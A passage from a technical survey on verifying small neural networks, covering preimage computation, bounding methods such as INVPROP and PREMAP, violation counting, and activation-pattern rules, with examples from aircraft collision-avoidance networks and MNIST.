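Nothing has to be inverted, so this works even if the layer maps many inputs to the same output.

A ReLU layer takes more work, because the computation has to go through every on-off combination of its units. Let $S$ be the set of units that are on, and write $D_S z$ for the sums $z$ with those outside $S$ set to zero. The combination then contributes the polytope

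$$\{z : A D_S z\le b,\; z_i\ge 0 \text{ for } i\in S,\; z_i\le 0 \text{ for } i\notin S\}.$$

The preimage under the layer is the union of these polytopes, and each of them goes back through the earlier layers separately.

In the two-input example from the section on slices, the network chooses class 1 when $h_1+h_2$ is at least 0.5, where $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1)$. With both units off, this condition becomes $0\ge 0.5$, which is impossible. With only $h_1$ on, it becomes $x_1\ge 1.5$ with $x_2\le 1$, and with only $h_2$ on, $x_2\ge 1.5$ with $x_1\le 1$. With both on, it becomes $x_1+x_2\ge 2.5$ with both inputs at least 1. Inside the square, these pieces match the ones we found by going forwards, but they also extend beyond it without limit.

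Searching without input limits can be useful. *The inverse problem for neural networks* describes a network with six hidden units that learned the curve $x^2/20$ from 100 points between $-20$ and $20$, where the curve never rises above 20. The network's preimage for outputs between 100 and 105 consists of two intervals, from about $-80.9$ to $-77.4$ and from 68.5 to 71.5. The true curve takes those values between 44.7 and 45.8 on either side of zero. Someone testing the network by running it on chosen inputs would have had no reason to try any near $-80$.

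### Exact preimages for collision avoidance

Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied this method to HorizontalCAS, an openly available relative of ACAS Xu. Its networks take the intruder's position and relative heading and choose among the same five turning advisories. Matoba and Fleuret trained their own small networks to pick the lookup table's best advisory without reproducing all the scores. They trained on only half the headings and obtained the other half by swapping left and right. This let a single layer of 24 units agree with the table more than 97 per cent of the time, about as often as an earlier network with five layers of 25.

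The published map comes from a network with only 16 hidden units and about 96 per cent agreement. The map fixes the intruder's heading, so it is an exact picture of a two-dimensional slice. SyReNN had already produced such pictures for much larger networks. The backward method does not need a slice, but the paper includes no preimage over all three inputs.

The paper makes a stronger case for using preimages to analyse whole encounters. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divided the possible states into cells and used verifiers to find which advisories the network could give in each cell. When a decision boundary passes through a cell, the analysis has to follow several advisories from every state in it, although the network gives only one in each state. On a grid with 40 divisions per dimension, Matoba and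 Fleuret found that 5.1 per cent of cells had corners with different advisories. With 200 divisions, the share was still 1 per cent. It falls roughly in proportion to cell width, so reducing it to 0.1 per cent would take about 2,000 divisions per dimension, or eight billion cells.

Exact preimages have no mixed cells, so they avoid the error that mixed cells introduce. That error may not matter, however, since Julian and Kochenderfer proved some of their networks safe despite it, assuming certain limits on how the aircraft moved. When they relaxed those limits, the analysis showed potentially unsafe encounters.

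Matoba and Fleuret also noticed "islands" of strong right turns inside an area of weak right turns on a map that Julian and Kochenderfer had drawn. The islands were absent from the lookup table, so they were approximation errors. This makes it more likely that the pockets Sotoudeh and Thakur flagged in ACAS Xu are approximation errors too, although the networks are different.

### Why exact computation becomes too slow

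A layer of $n$ ReLUs has $2^n$ on-off combinations, and $k$ such layers can have up to $2^{kn}$. One layer of an ACAS Xu network has about $10^{15}$ combinations, and all six layers together can have up to about $10^{90}$.

Most of these combinations are empty because no input produces them, but a backward computation is slow to eliminate them because it processes the late layers before determining which values the earlier layers can produce. *The inverse problem for neural networks* includes an example in which a piece remains after one step back and is eliminated at the next, because it contains only negative values, which a ReLU never outputs.

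*PREMAP* reports that Matoba and Fleuret's method took 3,175 seconds on average for a parking network with 20 hidden units, and 6,363 seconds for collision-avoidance networks with 21. The extra unit doubled the time, as the formula predicts, and both times work out to about 3 milliseconds per combination. At that rate, a single layer of 50 units would take more than 100,000 years.

This is partly a weakness of the method. The parking network has only two inputs, and if its 20 units form one layer, as the paper's appendix states, they divide the plane into at most 211 pieces. SyReNN creates only pieces that exist and would probably finish in well under a second. A reported speedup of thousands of times over "the exact method" therefore depends on which exact method was used. But SyReNN's fast cutting routine works only in two dimensions, so networks with more inputs usually require some approximation.

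### Bounding a ReLU with straight lines

Approximate methods avoid most of the on-off combinations by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose that a unit's sum $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$ for every input in some box. If $u\le 0$ the unit is always off, and if $l\ge 0$ it is always on, so no approximation is needed. If $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive, then

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

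The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. The lower line passes through the origin and never rises above the graph.

By substituting these lines one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, a program obtains affine bounds on the lead of class $k$ over each rival $j$:

$$L_j(x)\;\le\; f(x)_k-f(x)_j\;\le\; U_j(x).$$

The network assigns class $k$ to every input where all the $L_j$ are at least zero, and these inputs form a polytope inside the decision region. The inputs where every $U_j$ is at least zero form a polytope that contains the region.

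In the square example, both sums range from $-1$ to $1$, so each ReLU lies between $\alpha z$ and $(z+1)/2$. The lead of class 1 is $h_1+h_2-0.5$. With $\alpha=1$ for both units, the lower bound on this lead is $x_1+x_2-2.5$ and the upper bound is $(x_1+x_2-1)/2$. The under-approximation is therefore the triangle where $x_1+x_2\ge 2.5$, and the over-approximation is the part of the square where $x_1+x_2\ge 1$. With $\alpha=0$ for both units instead, the lower bound is $-0.5$ everywhere, so the under-approximation is empty.

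The usual measure of success is *coverage*, the computed volume divided by the true volume. It is at most 100 per cent for an under-approximation and at least 100 per cent for an over-approximation. Class 1 has a true area of 1.875, so the bounds above, 1.125 and 3.5, have coverage of 60 and 187 per cent.

Splitting the square into smaller boxes improves both figures, because more units become always on or always off within a box.

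| Boxes | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1.125 (60%) | 3.5 (187%) |
| Left and right halves | 1.5 (80%) | 2.75 (147%) |
| Left half and two right-hand quarters | 1.875 (100%) | 2.375 (127%) |
| Four quarters | 1.875 (100%) | 1.875 (100%) |

The permitted shapes also affect coverage. Suppose we fill class 1 from the inside using only rectangles. One rectangle can cover every point with $x_1\ge 1.5$, and another can cover the rest of the strip where $x_2\ge 1.5$. Together they cover 1.75 of the 1.875, or 93 per cent, and miss a small triangle in the bend. From the outside, the smallest convex shape around class 1 is its convex hull, which has an area of 2.875, so any single convex over-approximation has at least 153 per cent of the area of class 1, however good its bounds are.

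### INVPROP

INVPROP, the algorithm introduced in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, builds a convex over-approximation by bounding the region in several chosen directions. For a direction $c$, it finds a number $m$ such that $c\cdot x\ge m$ for every input $x$ in the region. Each of these inequalities defines a half-space that contains the region, so the intersection of the half-spaces also contains it. In the square example, the best value of $m$ for the direction $(1,1)$ is 1.5, because $x_1+x_2$ is never lower than that in class 1. A value of 1 would also be correct, but the half-space would include more of class 2.

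Most methods compute the range of each hidden unit from the input box alone. If the box is the whole input space, these ranges are so wide that they are almost useless. INVPROP narrows them by also using the condition on the output. In the example, an input gets class 2 only if $h_1+h_2$ is at most 0.5, so neither unit's sum can exceed 0.5, whereas the upper bound from the square alone is 1. A narrower range in one layer can help narrow those in the layers before and after it, so INVPROP goes through the layers repeatedly. In one test, this repetition shrank the over-approximation's volume by four orders of magnitude.

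That test concerned a controller for a moving object with a position and a speed. INVPROP computed an over-approximation of the states from which the controller would steer the object into an obstacle ten steps later. The result had 1.46 times the true volume and took 18 seconds. An earlier method, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds and returned a set 4,021 times too large. On a model of a quadrotor drone with six state variables, INVPROP again produced a much smaller set than ReBreach-LP, in about a third of the time. The paper reports a 257-fold reduction in volume, but the volumes it lists, 0.064 and 0.0000249, differ by a factor of about 2,570, so one of these numbers must be wrong.

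A further test shows the drawback of enclosing inputs in a convex region. INVPROP had to enclose the inputs that a classifier treats as familiar. The classifier had two ordinary classes and an extra output for unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation, one convex set | 147% | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP, one convex set | 439% | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, one convex set in each quarter of the input space | 114% | 12 s |

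Even exact optimisation could not do better than 147 per cent with one convex set and the 40 directions used. INVPROP did better in about 12 seconds by using a union of four convex sets, which can fit a bent region more closely.

INVPROP's running time grows with the square of the number of layers, and in high dimensions it is best suited to finding boxes, which need only two half-spaces per input dimension. On the largest network in the paper, which has 167,000 neurons, INVPROP only helps another verifier check robustness, which gives a yes-or-no result rather than a region.

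### PREMAP

PREMAP computes both under-approximations and over-approximations, each as a union of non-overlapping polytopes. *PREMAP* appeared in a journal in July 2025 and extends a method from *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), which computed only under-approximations.

PREMAP starts with one box and the affine bounds described above. It then repeatedly picks the box with the largest estimated difference between the true and computed volumes, splits it in two and computes new bounds for each half. It also adjusts the $\alpha$ of every undecided unit to bring the computed volume closer to the true one. The true volume is unknown, so PREMAP estimates it from random samples. It uses these estimates to choose where to split and when to stop, but they don't affect the correctness of the polytopes. A user can interrupt the program at any time and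 still have a valid approximation.

PREMAP can cut a box at the midpoint of one input's range or along the surface where a hidden unit switches. With few inputs, cutting the inputs works better because one cut can fix the states of several units at once. For a network that balances a pole on a cart, over one range of states, cutting the inputs needed 3 polytopes, compared with 106 for cutting at hidden units. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, trying each input cut takes too much memory and time, so PREMAP cuts at hidden units.

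The table gives the results for low-dimensional tasks, using the widest input ranges tested for the last three. The program stopped at a target coverage of 90 or 110 per cent for the first two tasks and 75 or 125 per cent for the others.

| Task | Hidden units | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 20 | 4 polytopes, 94.5%, 1.1 s | 4 polytopes, 108.1%, 1.1 s |
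| VerticalCAS | 21 | 15 polytopes, 90.8%, 10.8 s | 1 polytope, 104.1%, 1.0 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 × 64 | 66 polytopes, 75.5%, 31 s | 22 polytopes, 124.6%, 11 s |
| Lunar lander | 2 × 64 | 97 polytopes, 75.1%, 76 s | 90 polytopes, 124.9%, 72 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 2 × 256 | 677 polytopes, 75.0%, 590 s | 43 polytopes, 124.4%, 42 s |

The VerticalCAS networks take four inputs, but the test fixed one of them, the intruder's climb rate, so its results cover only a three-dimensional slice of the input space. These networks are also far smaller than those of ACAS Xu.

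INVPROP can now also compute under-approximations, and *PREMAP* compares the two programs. On the parking task, INVPROP gave a slightly tighter over-approximation in less time. PREMAP did much better on the control tasks. For a Dubins rejoin region, its under-approximation covered 76.5 per cent of the region in 13 seconds, while INVPROP's covered 44.1 per cent after six minutes.

For images, PREMAP computes only the part of a decision region close to a given image. The test network classifies MNIST digits and has six layers of 100 units. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09, PREMAP covered 75 per cent of the correctly classified inputs with 563 polytopes in about six minutes. The 2025 edition made this possible by using the hidden unit's known sign on each side of a cut to compute the bounds there. Without this change, 733 polytopes covered only 16.5 per cent.

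The method leaves much of the region uncovered when pixels can change by larger amounts, even if only a few pixels change. When a four-by-four square of pixels in the centre of the image could take any values, 678 polytopes covered 43 per cent of the region. For an eight-by-seven patch in a corner, 954 polytopes covered 21 per cent. In the whole input space, all 784 pixels can take any values, so a complete map of an image classifier is far from feasible.

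### What the errors mean for a reviewer

Every input in an under-approximation gets the class shown. A blank area means only that the program has not established the class there, so the under-approximation may omit a dangerous region. Suppose class 1 in the square example means "strong turn" and a strong turn would be dangerous near $(1.3,1.4)$. The network assigns class 1 to that point, but the point lies in the triangle that the two rectangles miss. A reviewer who assumed the blank area was class 2 would overlook the danger.

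An over-approximation can show a pocket that doesn't exist. The convex hull of class 1 includes $(1,1)$, where both hidden units output zero and the network predicts class 2. A reviewer who relied on the hull might report a dangerous strong turn in the middle of the square.

A false alarm is usually less serious than a missing pocket, because the reviewer can run the network on a suspicious input and see which class it gives, whereas nothing prompts her to check a pocket she can't see. An over-approximation is therefore better for ruling out a fault. If an over-approximation of "clear of conflict" contains no position directly ahead of the aircraft, the network never outputs that advice there. An under-approximation is better for confirming a fault, since every bad input it contains is real.

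Approximating every class is more useful than approximating only one. Under-approximations of different classes can overlap only where scores tie, so the inputs that none of them covers are the ones that need more work. Over-approximations can overlap elsewhere too, but an input that lies in only one of them must belong to that class.

High coverage is weak evidence that no pocket is missing. If a separate pocket makes up 0.1 per cent of a class's volume, omitting it lowers coverage by only 0.1 percentage points. PREMAP splits the boxes with the largest missing volume first, so it may meet a 90 per cent target long before it reaches the pocket. *PREMAP* also reports that two polytopes covered 100 per cent of a box around an MNIST image, "up to sampling error", but that figure alone does not prove that they fill the box.

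Restricting the preimage computation to an area where the dangerous class should not occur helps because coverage is then measured against the pocket of inputs in that area assigned to the class. Samples can still miss this pocket, which affects when PREMAP stops, because its stopping rule multiplies the target coverage by a sample-based estimate of the true volume. If every sample misses the pocket, the estimate is zero and an under-approximation stops immediately. An over-approximation keeps shrinking until it looks empty or reaches the limit on splits, and it still contains the pocket if there is one.

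Even a good approximation may be hard to inspect. The 66 polytopes for the pole-balancing network lie in a four-dimensional space, so a reviewer can't plot them directly. The reviewer can look at slices through them or measure something simpler, such as how much of the input space they fill.

### Counting the inputs that violate a property

A counterexample found by a verifier does not show how many other inputs violate the property. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore study the problem of counting all the inputs that violate a property. They round inputs to a fixed number of decimal places so that the count is finite. The *violation rate* is the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs the property covers.

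Their exact method calls an ordinary verifier repeatedly. The verifier first searches a box of inputs for a violation. If there is none, the box adds nothing to the count. Otherwise the verifier searches for an input that obeys the property, and if there is none, every input in the box counts as a violation. If the box contains both kinds, the method cuts it in half and repeats the two searches in each half. In the square example, a few cuts would settle the straight parts of the boundary, since they lie at 1.5. Along the diagonal part, the method would have to keep cutting down to the rounding limit.

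Counting is harder in general than finding one counterexample. The decision problem, whether any violation exists, is NP-complete. The counting problem is #P-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of every problem in NP. To see why, take a logical formula such as "($p$ or $q$ or not $r$) and ...", in which every clause has three parts. Let each network input be 0 for false or 1 for true. The network can compute

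$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-p-q-(1-r)\bigr),$$

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Adding up these values for all the clauses gives the number of true clauses. If we define a violation as an input for which this total equals the number of clauses, then each violation is one way of making the whole formula true. Counting violations therefore counts the formula's solutions, which is a standard #P-complete problem. Marzari and colleagues base their proof on the same one-to-one match, using the network construction from *Reluplex*.

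The exact method took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues therefore propose a randomised method, CountingProVe. It samples violations in a box, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this $s$ times, then counts the violations in the remaining box. Each violation had a $2^{-s}$ chance of ending up in that box, so multiplying the count by $2^s$ gives the right total on average.

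A single estimate could still be far too high. CountingProVe divides it by $2^{\beta}$ for some small $\beta$, so by Markov's inequality the chance of an overestimate is below $2^{-\beta}$. It then takes the lowest of $t$ independent estimates, which exceeds the true rate with probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta=0.02$ and $t=350$, this bound is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8 per cent. Applying the same method to the inputs that obey the property gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

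Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" never score worst when the intruder is distant and slow. For one network, the method took four hours to bound the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent. For another network, the bounds were 0.45 and 5.01 per cent.

Plain random sampling would do better for rates of this size. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that a million uniformly random inputs estimate any violation rate to within about 0.16 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, and a small network can process that many quickly. CountingProVe might have an advantage for violations too rare to turn up in a sample, but these ACAS Xu results do not show it. Neither method gives the probability of a violation in flight unless real encounters are spread evenly over the box, which is unlikely.

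### Listing safe boxes with ε-ProVe

A violation rate does not show where the violations are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, addresses the harder task of listing all the safe areas. Adding up the sizes of the areas in an exact list would give the count, so this problem is #P-hard too.

ε-ProVe returns a list of boxes whose sides are at least ε long. It first rewrites the property so that a single output is at least zero exactly when the property holds. For example, it can check that score 2 exceeds score 1 by adding a unit that subtracts score 1 from score 2. It then runs the network on $n$ random inputs from a box. If the lowest output is zero or more, it marks the box as safe. If the highest is negative, it marks the box as unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again.

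The guarantee comes from a result published by the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1942. If all $n$ samples are safe, then with confidence

$$1-R^n$$

at least a fraction $R$ of the box is safe. The arithmetic is the same as for random points on a slice, so 99 per cent confidence that 99.9 per cent of a box is safe again takes about 4,600 samples.

ε-ProVe's guarantee is much weaker than PREMAP's, which covers every input in its polytopes. A box that ε-ProVe marks as safe may still contain an unsafe region that fills 0.1 per cent of it without violating the guarantee. The confidence also applies to each box separately, so among 100 boxes tested at 99 per cent confidence, up to one on average could fall short of the promised fraction. Raising the confidence to 99.99 per cent lowers that average to at most 0.01 and only doubles the number of samples.

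In return, ε-ProVe needs only the network's outputs, so it doesn't have to bound every hidden unit. Its boxes are also easier to read than general polytopes, because each box is defined by one range per input.

### Using a class in place of a property

Counting violations and listing safe boxes both require somebody to state a property first. But the methods only need a condition on the output, and "the output is class $c$" is such a condition. We can write it as a single number that is positive when class $c$ wins:

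$$y^*=f(x)_c-\max_{j\ne c}f(x)_j .$$

A few extra ReLUs can compute the maximum, since $\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, so tools built for ReLU networks can process this condition without any change.

With this condition, the violation rate is the share of inputs that the network assigns to class $c$. For class 1 in the square example, this share is 1.875 out of 4, or about 47 per cent. ε-ProVe can likewise label a box with a class if the network assigns all the sampled inputs to that class. The guarantee is then that at least a fraction $R$ of the box belongs to that class.

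The user still has to choose which inputs to examine, but she doesn't have to say which outputs are safe. She might compute how often the network gives each ACAS Xu advisory for positions close ahead of the aircraft, see that it gives "clear of conflict" for 1 per cent of them, and look for the inputs responsible. She might miss those inputs if she examined a larger part of the input space. Inputs that fill 1 per cent of a small box fill only 0.001 per cent of a space a thousand times larger, where their share would look like zero.

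## Describing class regions by rules and activation patterns

A computed class region can consist of hundreds or thousands of polytopes. A reviewer reading a list of them would be unlikely to notice an odd decision, so she needs a shorter description, even if it leaves out part of the region.

A description of a class region can use the inputs, as in "the intruder is close and to the right", or the hidden units, as in "units 3 and 8 are on and unit 5 is off". A few conditions on hidden units can cover a large, irregular region, but a reader can't tell from them where the region lies.

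### Patterns that guarantee a class

Gopinath and colleagues look for activation patterns that guarantee a class. Each pattern fixes some units as on or off and leaves the others free. A pattern guarantees a class if the network assigns that class to every input that produces the pattern, including inputs outside the data. The *support* of a pattern is the number of inputs in a dataset that produce it.

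Their running example has two inputs and two layers of two hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),$$
$$g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h_1-0.2h_2),\qquad g_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5h_1+0.1h_2).$$

The score of class 1 is $g_1-g_2$, and the score of class 2 is $g_2-g_1$.

When $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off, $g_1$ is positive and $g_2$ is zero, so the network predicts class 1. This pattern is an *input property*, meaning that if it includes a unit, it also includes every unit that feeds into that one. Its conditions therefore reduce to linear inequalities in the inputs, here $x_1>x_2$ and $x_1+x_2\le 0$. They define a convex region that fills a quarter of the plane.

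A *layer property* constrains only the units in one layer. If $g_1$ is on, then $h_1$ exceeds $0.4h_2$, so $g_2$ is off and class 1 again has the higher score. The single condition "$g_1$ is on" covers every input where class 1 has the higher score, about 44 per cent of the plane. In general, a layer property covers a union of polytopes, one for each possible combination of states in the earlier layers.

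Gopinath and colleagues find an input property by starting with one input and its full activation pattern. They remove the constraints on all the units in the last hidden layer and use a verifier to check whether the remaining pattern still guarantees the class. If it does, they do the same for the layer before that, and so on. When the guarantee fails, they restore that layer's constraints and try removing them one unit at a time. The number of verifier calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of units in the widest layer.

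Gopinath and colleagues infer layer properties from data. They run the network on many inputs, record which units in a layer are on, and train a decision tree to predict the class from these records. Each path through the tree that leads to a single class gives a candidate pattern, which they check with the verifier.

The verifier is needed because the data may contain no input that breaks a pattern. Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the tree with five inputs, $(0,-1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(4,3)$ and $(1,-1)$. Only $(0,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$ turn $h_2$ off, and both get class 1, so a tree could learn that "$h_2$ is off" guarantees class 1. This rule is false because $(-2,0)$ turns both $h_1$ and $h_2$ off, and the two scores then tie at zero. The rule still fits all five inputs because none of them turns both off.

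When the verifier finds a counterexample, Gopinath and colleagues strengthen the pattern by adding every unit in the layer that has the same state for all the supporting inputs. If the proof still fails, they fix the whole layer to the states that one supporting input produces. If the proof fails again, they discard the pattern.

### What the proofs cover on ACAS Xu

Gopinath and colleagues applied this method to one ACAS Xu network, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. Their most widely shared pattern was for "clear of conflict" in the fifth hidden layer, and about 109,000 inputs, or 28 per cent of the data, produced it. They proved a property based on this pattern within five minutes, but only after strengthening it twice. In another proof using the same pattern, the strengthened version fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units. They do not report how many of the 109,000 inputs still produce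 the pattern after strengthening.

They also proved 3,600 input properties derived from this pattern, each in about a minute. Together these properties correspond to 5,532 inputs, or about 1.5 each. For some other input patterns with high support, the verifier could not finish a proof within 12 hours.

Turning advice is even more fragmented. In the fifth layer, the tree produced 776 patterns for "weak left", which together cover only 3,742 inputs. The largest covers 120. This fragmentation is a serious weakness for auditing because all three suspicious features on Sotoudeh and Thakur's map involved turns.

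Layer properties also covered more training images than input properties on a small digit-recognition network with ten layers of ten units. Half of the 22 input properties listed covered fewer than 20 of the 60,000 training images. Five patterns in the later layers, each with six or seven units, covered between 3,075 and 5,333.

### Turning patterns into readable rules

A reviewer can't recognise unsafe behaviour from an activation pattern that only states whether each of 48 units is on or off. She could look at example inputs that produce the pattern, but these might not include the dangerous ones. Gopinath and colleagues therefore use a linear-programming solver to fit a box inside an input property, maximizing the sum of the box's widths. The box gives a range for each named input, so the reviewer can read it as a rule.

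One such rule gives "strong left" when the intruder is 499 feet away on the right, anywhere from 18 degrees off the nose to directly behind. The rule also sets ranges for the intruder's heading and both speeds. A reviewer can judge this rule without knowing anything about the network, because a hard left turn makes sense when the intruder is very close on the right. If the advice had been "strong right", the reviewer could have flagged every input the rule covers.

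Gopinath and colleagues also start from an input that satisfies a property and remove the input values that aren't needed to guarantee it. They found that the advice is "clear of conflict" at any combination of speeds when an intruder is 48,608 feet directly behind and flying in nearly the opposite direction. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and new to them.

These rules cover less than they seem to. The first holds only at exactly 499 feet, and the second fixes distance, angle and heading at single values. The appendix lists 20 more boxes, all for "clear of conflict" and with headings within about 0.01 radians of each other. The experts' approval is weak evidence that they would spot a bad rule, because the paper doesn't mention any rule they rejected.

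Once a reviewer has turned a flag into a specification, layer patterns can also help verify it. A verifier can prove that an input condition leads to a pattern and that the pattern leads to a class, instead of proving directly that the condition leads to the class. This cut one ACAS Xu proof from 31 minutes to 7. Gopinath and colleagues also used the patterns to split a larger query, which had timed out after 12 hours, into parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

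### Prophecy

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns this method into a tool. Its rules can use thresholds other than zero, such as "unit 4 is above 0.7", and can predict whether the network's answer is correct. The table shows three rules for a digit-recognition network. Precision is the share of test images matching a rule that have the predicted outcome, and recall is the share of images with that outcome that match the rule.

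| Predicted outcome | Conditions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly read as 2 | On-off states in a 32-unit layer | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| Correctly read as 5 | Thresholds in the 10-unit last layer | 100% | 78.2% |
| Misread | Thresholds in the 32-unit layer | 80% | 30% |

All three rules were perfectly precise on the training data, so two of them fail on kinds of image that the training data did not contain. The rule for 5, which looks best, does little more than restate how the network picks a class. The ten units in the last layer are the scores for the ten digits, and the rule requires a score above 2,202.6 for 5 and mostly sets upper limits on the others. It also allows a score of up to 2,664 for 9, so the conditions alone don't ensure that 5 has the highest score.

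For an auditor, the most useful rule is the one that predicts mistakes. It matches 54 training images, which she can inspect to see what they have in common. To learn this rule, the tool needed correct labels to identify which answers were mistakes.

To prove a rule, Prophecy's solver checks a box around the rule's supporting inputs, with similar limits on the values in the chosen layer, rather than every input that matches the rule. If that proof fails, the tool narrows the layer's values to those of one input, and if necessary it then fixes the input itself. This last check always succeeds because the network's answer on that input is already known. Users therefore need to check whether a successful proof covers a region or a single point.

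### One activation pattern per class

Geng and colleagues look for one pattern that most inputs of a class share, instead of a tree with hundreds of patterns. They run the network on all the training inputs of that class. A unit enters the pattern as "on" if it is on for at least a share $\delta$ of these inputs, and as "off" if it is off for at least that share. The other units can be either on or off.

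Setting $\delta$ below 1 allows exceptions for each unit but makes the whole pattern stricter, because more units qualify and each adds a condition. The table shows results summed over all ten digits in the MNIST test set of 10,000 images.

| $\delta$ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases where an image follows another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
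| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

For the digit 1 with $\delta=0.99$, a verifier proved that the network classifies every possible input that follows the pattern as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 follow it, which is the 84 per cent mentioned earlier, compared with 0 per cent for local robustness. The average for all ten digits is 78 per cent, but the paper reports a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1.

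Such a proof shows how the network classifies inputs, not whether the classification is correct. Geng and colleagues show a test image that is labelled 7 but follows their verified pattern for 1, so the network is guaranteed to classify it as a 1. They suspect the label is wrong, but only a person looking at the image can decide.

The method works less well on CIFAR-10 photographs. No pattern exists there at $\delta=1$, presumably because no unit is in the same state for every training image of a class. Geng and colleagues therefore combined a looser pattern with a limit on how far each pixel could change. With $\delta=0.9$ and pixel changes of up to 0.12, they verified 3 of 7 images, and each proof excluded only one wrong class.

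A pattern chosen by majority is also likely to exclude the inputs an auditor most wants to see. Suppose a small dangerous region contains 0.5 per cent of a class's training inputs, and some unit is off for those inputs but on for the rest of the class. The unit is on for 99.5 per cent of the class, so with $\delta=0.99$ the pattern requires it to be on, which excludes the dangerous region. An auditor might learn more from inputs that the network assigns to the class but that don't match its pattern. She could collect these from the data or by sampling, and inspect them first.

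### Smaller patterns

A pattern with fewer conditions covers more inputs and is easier to study. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, start with the full pattern for a class and try removing the condition on each unit in turn. If a verifier can still prove that the pattern guarantees the class, they leave the condition out. If the verifier finds a counterexample or takes more than five minutes, they put the condition back.

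| Network and class | Units before | Units after | Test inputs covered before | Test inputs covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | 102 | 31 | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Breast cancer, label 1 | 93 | 32 | 80.3% | 94.4% |
| MNIST, digit 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

The gain in coverage is large and comes with a proof. On MNIST, achieving it took more than 700 verifier calls per digit. Freeing random groups of units took about 30 calls but covered roughly five percentage points less of the data. However, a description with 480 conditions is too long to be readable, and the paper leaves the interpretation of individual units to future work.

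In the same paper's test on the "weak left" region of an ACAS Xu network in a head-on encounter, boxes around three reference points covered 4.2 per cent of the region, while one pattern shared by the three points covered 10.6 per cent. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.4 per cent. Freeing units raised this to 32.4 per cent, which still left out about two thirds of the region.

Current verifiers cannot check such patterns for VGG-19, a large image network. Geng, Wang and colleagues instead estimated which units matter by finding those that change state in adversarial examples. In their tests, the resulting patterns rejected every adversarial example, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that they would reject all others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* seeks provable guarantees for a related kind of description, a *circuit*, which is a small part of a network that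 accounts for some of its behaviour.

### DeepSafe

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) builds regions from labelled inputs without using the hidden units. It first groups nearby inputs into as many clusters as there are labels, then keeps splitting any cluster with mixed labels until every cluster has a single label. It then draws a ball around each cluster's centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre. The method assumes that every input in the ball should have the cluster's label.

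For each wrong class, a verifier then searches the ball for an input where that class scores higher than the cluster's label. A proof that rules out only some of the wrong classes can still be useful. In a traffic-light classifier, for example, ruling out red for a green light may matter more than ruling out yellow.

DeepSafe grouped about 2.7 million labelled ACAS Xu inputs into 7,100 clusters with more than one input. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest for up to 12 hours each. They proved 18 clusters safe against every wrong class and 9 safe against only some. The verifier found counterexamples in 6 and reached no result for 3. The paper does not account for the other four. The network probably had its worst faults elsewhere, since the densest clusters are where it had the most examples to learn from.

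The proofs cover less of each cluster than the description suggests. The program forms clusters using ordinary straight-line distance, but the verifier can handle only Manhattan distance, the sum of the changes in all the inputs. For radius $r$ in five dimensions, the ratio of the two volumes is

$$\frac{2^5r^5/5!}{8\pi^2r^5/15}\approx 0.05 .$$

A "safe" result on ACAS Xu therefore covers only about a twentieth of the ball's volume.

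Each counterexample is easy to judge because it is a specific encounter with a distance, an angle, a heading and two speeds. The network's developers suggested looking for cases with the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. With this restriction, counterexamples remained in four of the six clusters, and in some of them the network advised "strong left" where the label was "strong right". The experts accepted these as real errors but considered them unimportant because they occurred at short range or near a boundary.

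A reviewer can therefore use DeepSafe to find where the network disagrees with nearby labels, but not to find a fault that they share. If the training data contain the weak-left band and the network reproduces it, the program will report those clusters as safe. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster's label and the network's output can agree and both be wrong.

### Checking a whole list of rules

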